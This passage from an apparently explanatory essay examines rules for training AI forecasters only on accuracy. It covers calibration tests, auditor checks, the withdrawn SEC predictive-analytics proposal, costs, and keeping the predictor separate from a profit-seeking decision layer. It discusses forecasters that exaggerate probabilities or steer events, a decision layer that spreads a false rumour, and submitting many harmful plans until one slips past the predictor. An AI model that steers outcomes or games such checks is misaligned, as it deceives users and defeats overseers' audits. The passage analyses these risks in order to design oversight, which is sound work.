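The forecaster would train only on questions whose outcomes it couldn't have affected. These could include open questions if the forecaster has read-only tools and, until the questions resolve, the company keeps the forecasts private and doesn't act on them.

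Finally, the company would test calibration after every change and at regular intervals, using forecasts it hadn't published. These tests need a lot of questions. If a model answers 30% and the events happen 25% of the time, the company needs about 300 questions for that gap of five percentage points to be twice the typical variation due to luck. For a two-point gap, it needs about 2,000. The company should test questions with money at stake separately, since an average over all questions could hide exaggerated forecasts on them.

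### What an auditor could check

An outside auditor with access to the files and logs could verify the fingerprint, compare the list of rewards with the training code and recompute the scores. They could also ask the forecaster the same question twice with identical evidence, mentioning only once that the company has bet on "yes". The two probabilities should match, and the auditor could check this before the outcome is known.

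The company could test whether its forecasts influence events by withholding a random half of them until the events resolve. Suppose forecasts of 70% come true 70% of the time when published but only 55% of the time when withheld. Publication is then probably changing events, even though the published forecasts alone would look well calibrated. About 80 forecasts in each group would be enough to distinguish a gap this large from typical chance variation. The company couldn't tell from this test whether the model was trying to influence anyone.

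Some breaches would go undetected. A manager who drops a version of the forecaster because traders disliked it may leave no record of the reason. A company that licenses its base model may not know how the supplier trained it. Even inspecting the code would not fully settle whether training followed the rule, because Bengio and colleagues have not worked out exactly how a ban on explicit rewards for consequences relates to the mathematical symmetry they want training to have.

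Even keeping usefulness out of training entirely would not prove that the model has no goals. The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* includes the objection that training that favors simpler models may produce one that tries to affect the world, even if nobody selected for that behavior.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

A 2023 proposal from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shows what some of these checks might look like as legal rules. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology in their dealings with investors to look for conflicts of interest in the technology, decide whether any put the firm's interests ahead of investors', and eliminate or neutralize those that did. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued in the SEC's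 *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that a brokerage app has a conflict if it uses a function to optimize for its own interests as well as the customer's.

The SEC defined a conflict broadly, as existing whenever the technology took any interest of the firm into account, however slightly. One of its examples was a neural network that gives investment advice and whose data includes the firm's profit or revenue.

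Firms would have had to test the technology before using it, before any material change, and periodically after that. They would also have had to keep written descriptions of it and its conflicts, and review their procedures every year. For complex systems, the SEC suggested comparing the results with and without a particular factor to see whether the system was optimizing for the firm's interests or a proxy for them. A firm that couldn't identify the conflicts in an opaque model would probably have had to modify it, restrict its use or stop using it with investors.

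These requirements could have exposed an adviser that chose its forecaster based on how much revenue the forecaster brought the firm. But they would have missed much that matters for accuracy-only training. A forecaster trained on investors' profits might have met them even if it had learned to exaggerate. The rules didn't apply to a firm investing its own money, or to companies that sell forecasts but aren't brokers or advisers. The SEC also left open whether retraining an unchanged algorithm on very different data would count as a material change.

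Critics thought the proposal covered too much. PLANADVISER's *SEC Proposal Would Require Elimination of Conflicts When Using AI* reports that SEC commissioner Hester Peirce suggested it could apply to some uses of an Excel spreadsheet. The proposal gives an example of a spreadsheet it would cover.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. According to its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would have to start again with a new proposal. A revival looks unlikely for now, since the SEC's head of investment management wants to encourage firms to innovate with AI, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* (2025).

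The SEC still supervises how firms use AI, as the same law firm notes in *Risk #3* (2026). AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities* reports that examiners will review whether firms describe their AI accurately. An adviser that advertised accuracy-only training might have to show that the claim was true, but the review doesn't require anyone to train that way.

### Who would pay for the rule

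Trading firms already have reasons to adopt parts of the rule. Wang and colleagues argue that training a trading policy in live prediction markets is impractical because every experiment costs real money. A firm that agrees would want a separate decision layer even if it didn't care about AI safety.

Record-keeping would add costs. In May 2026, two investment industry groups asked the SEC to modernize its record-keeping rule for advisers. Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* reports that their letter mentions AI making record-keeping harder because it generates so much varied data. Small forecasting companies would find the fixed costs of logs and audits hardest to afford.

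The rule could also mean giving up profitable training methods. U.S. Bank's researchers, for example, earned more in a simulation by training a model on the bank's costs. A ban would keep such a model's probabilities honest but do little to prevent steering, because forecasts cannot affect past payments. It would therefore make sense for the rule to allow a declared usefulness reward on past events, with a warning that the probabilities suit one user's costs, but still forbid any reward or selection based on the effects of live forecasts.

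Developers and their customers would pay for all this, while much of the benefit would go to other people, such as depositors at a bank that a forecast might ruin. Companies therefore have too little reason to adopt the rule voluntarily, especially where their forecasts have the most influence. The cost is easier to justify if the number of checks increases with a forecaster's influence, from a few for one that predicts tomorrow's rain to all of them for one whose published forecasts can move share prices or bank deposits.

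### A pure predictor in a profit-seeking system

A fund could follow this rule fully and still build a harmful profit-seeking system around its forecaster. Suppose its decision layer queries the forecaster for the probability that a share price will fall if the fund spreads a false rumor. An honest forecaster may correctly return a high probability, and a decision layer designed only to maximize profit will then spread the rumor.

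Wiblin raised a related objection, telling Bengio that the world is demanding agents with goals. Bengio accepted that companies are building them, but said that in the short term a predictor without goals of its own could improve the guardrails companies already use to monitor such agents.

The separation also makes the system easier to inspect. If the decision layer is ordinary code, an auditor can read what it maximizes and which actions it forbids, then test the predictor separately. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that a model can produce goal-seeking behavior without sharing the goals behind it, and that it should be possible to tell whether it shares them. If the fund had trained a single model on profit, the auditor would have no separate objective to read, and any estimate of a trade's harm would come from a model rewarded for profitable trades.

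This advantage shrinks if the decision layer is itself a language model trained on profit, because its goals would be hard to read too. Even a simple program can exploit a predictor's mistakes by trying many plans. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a program that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An auditor therefore has to test the predictor and decision layer together as well as separately, and the company should limit how many plans the program can submit after a rejection.
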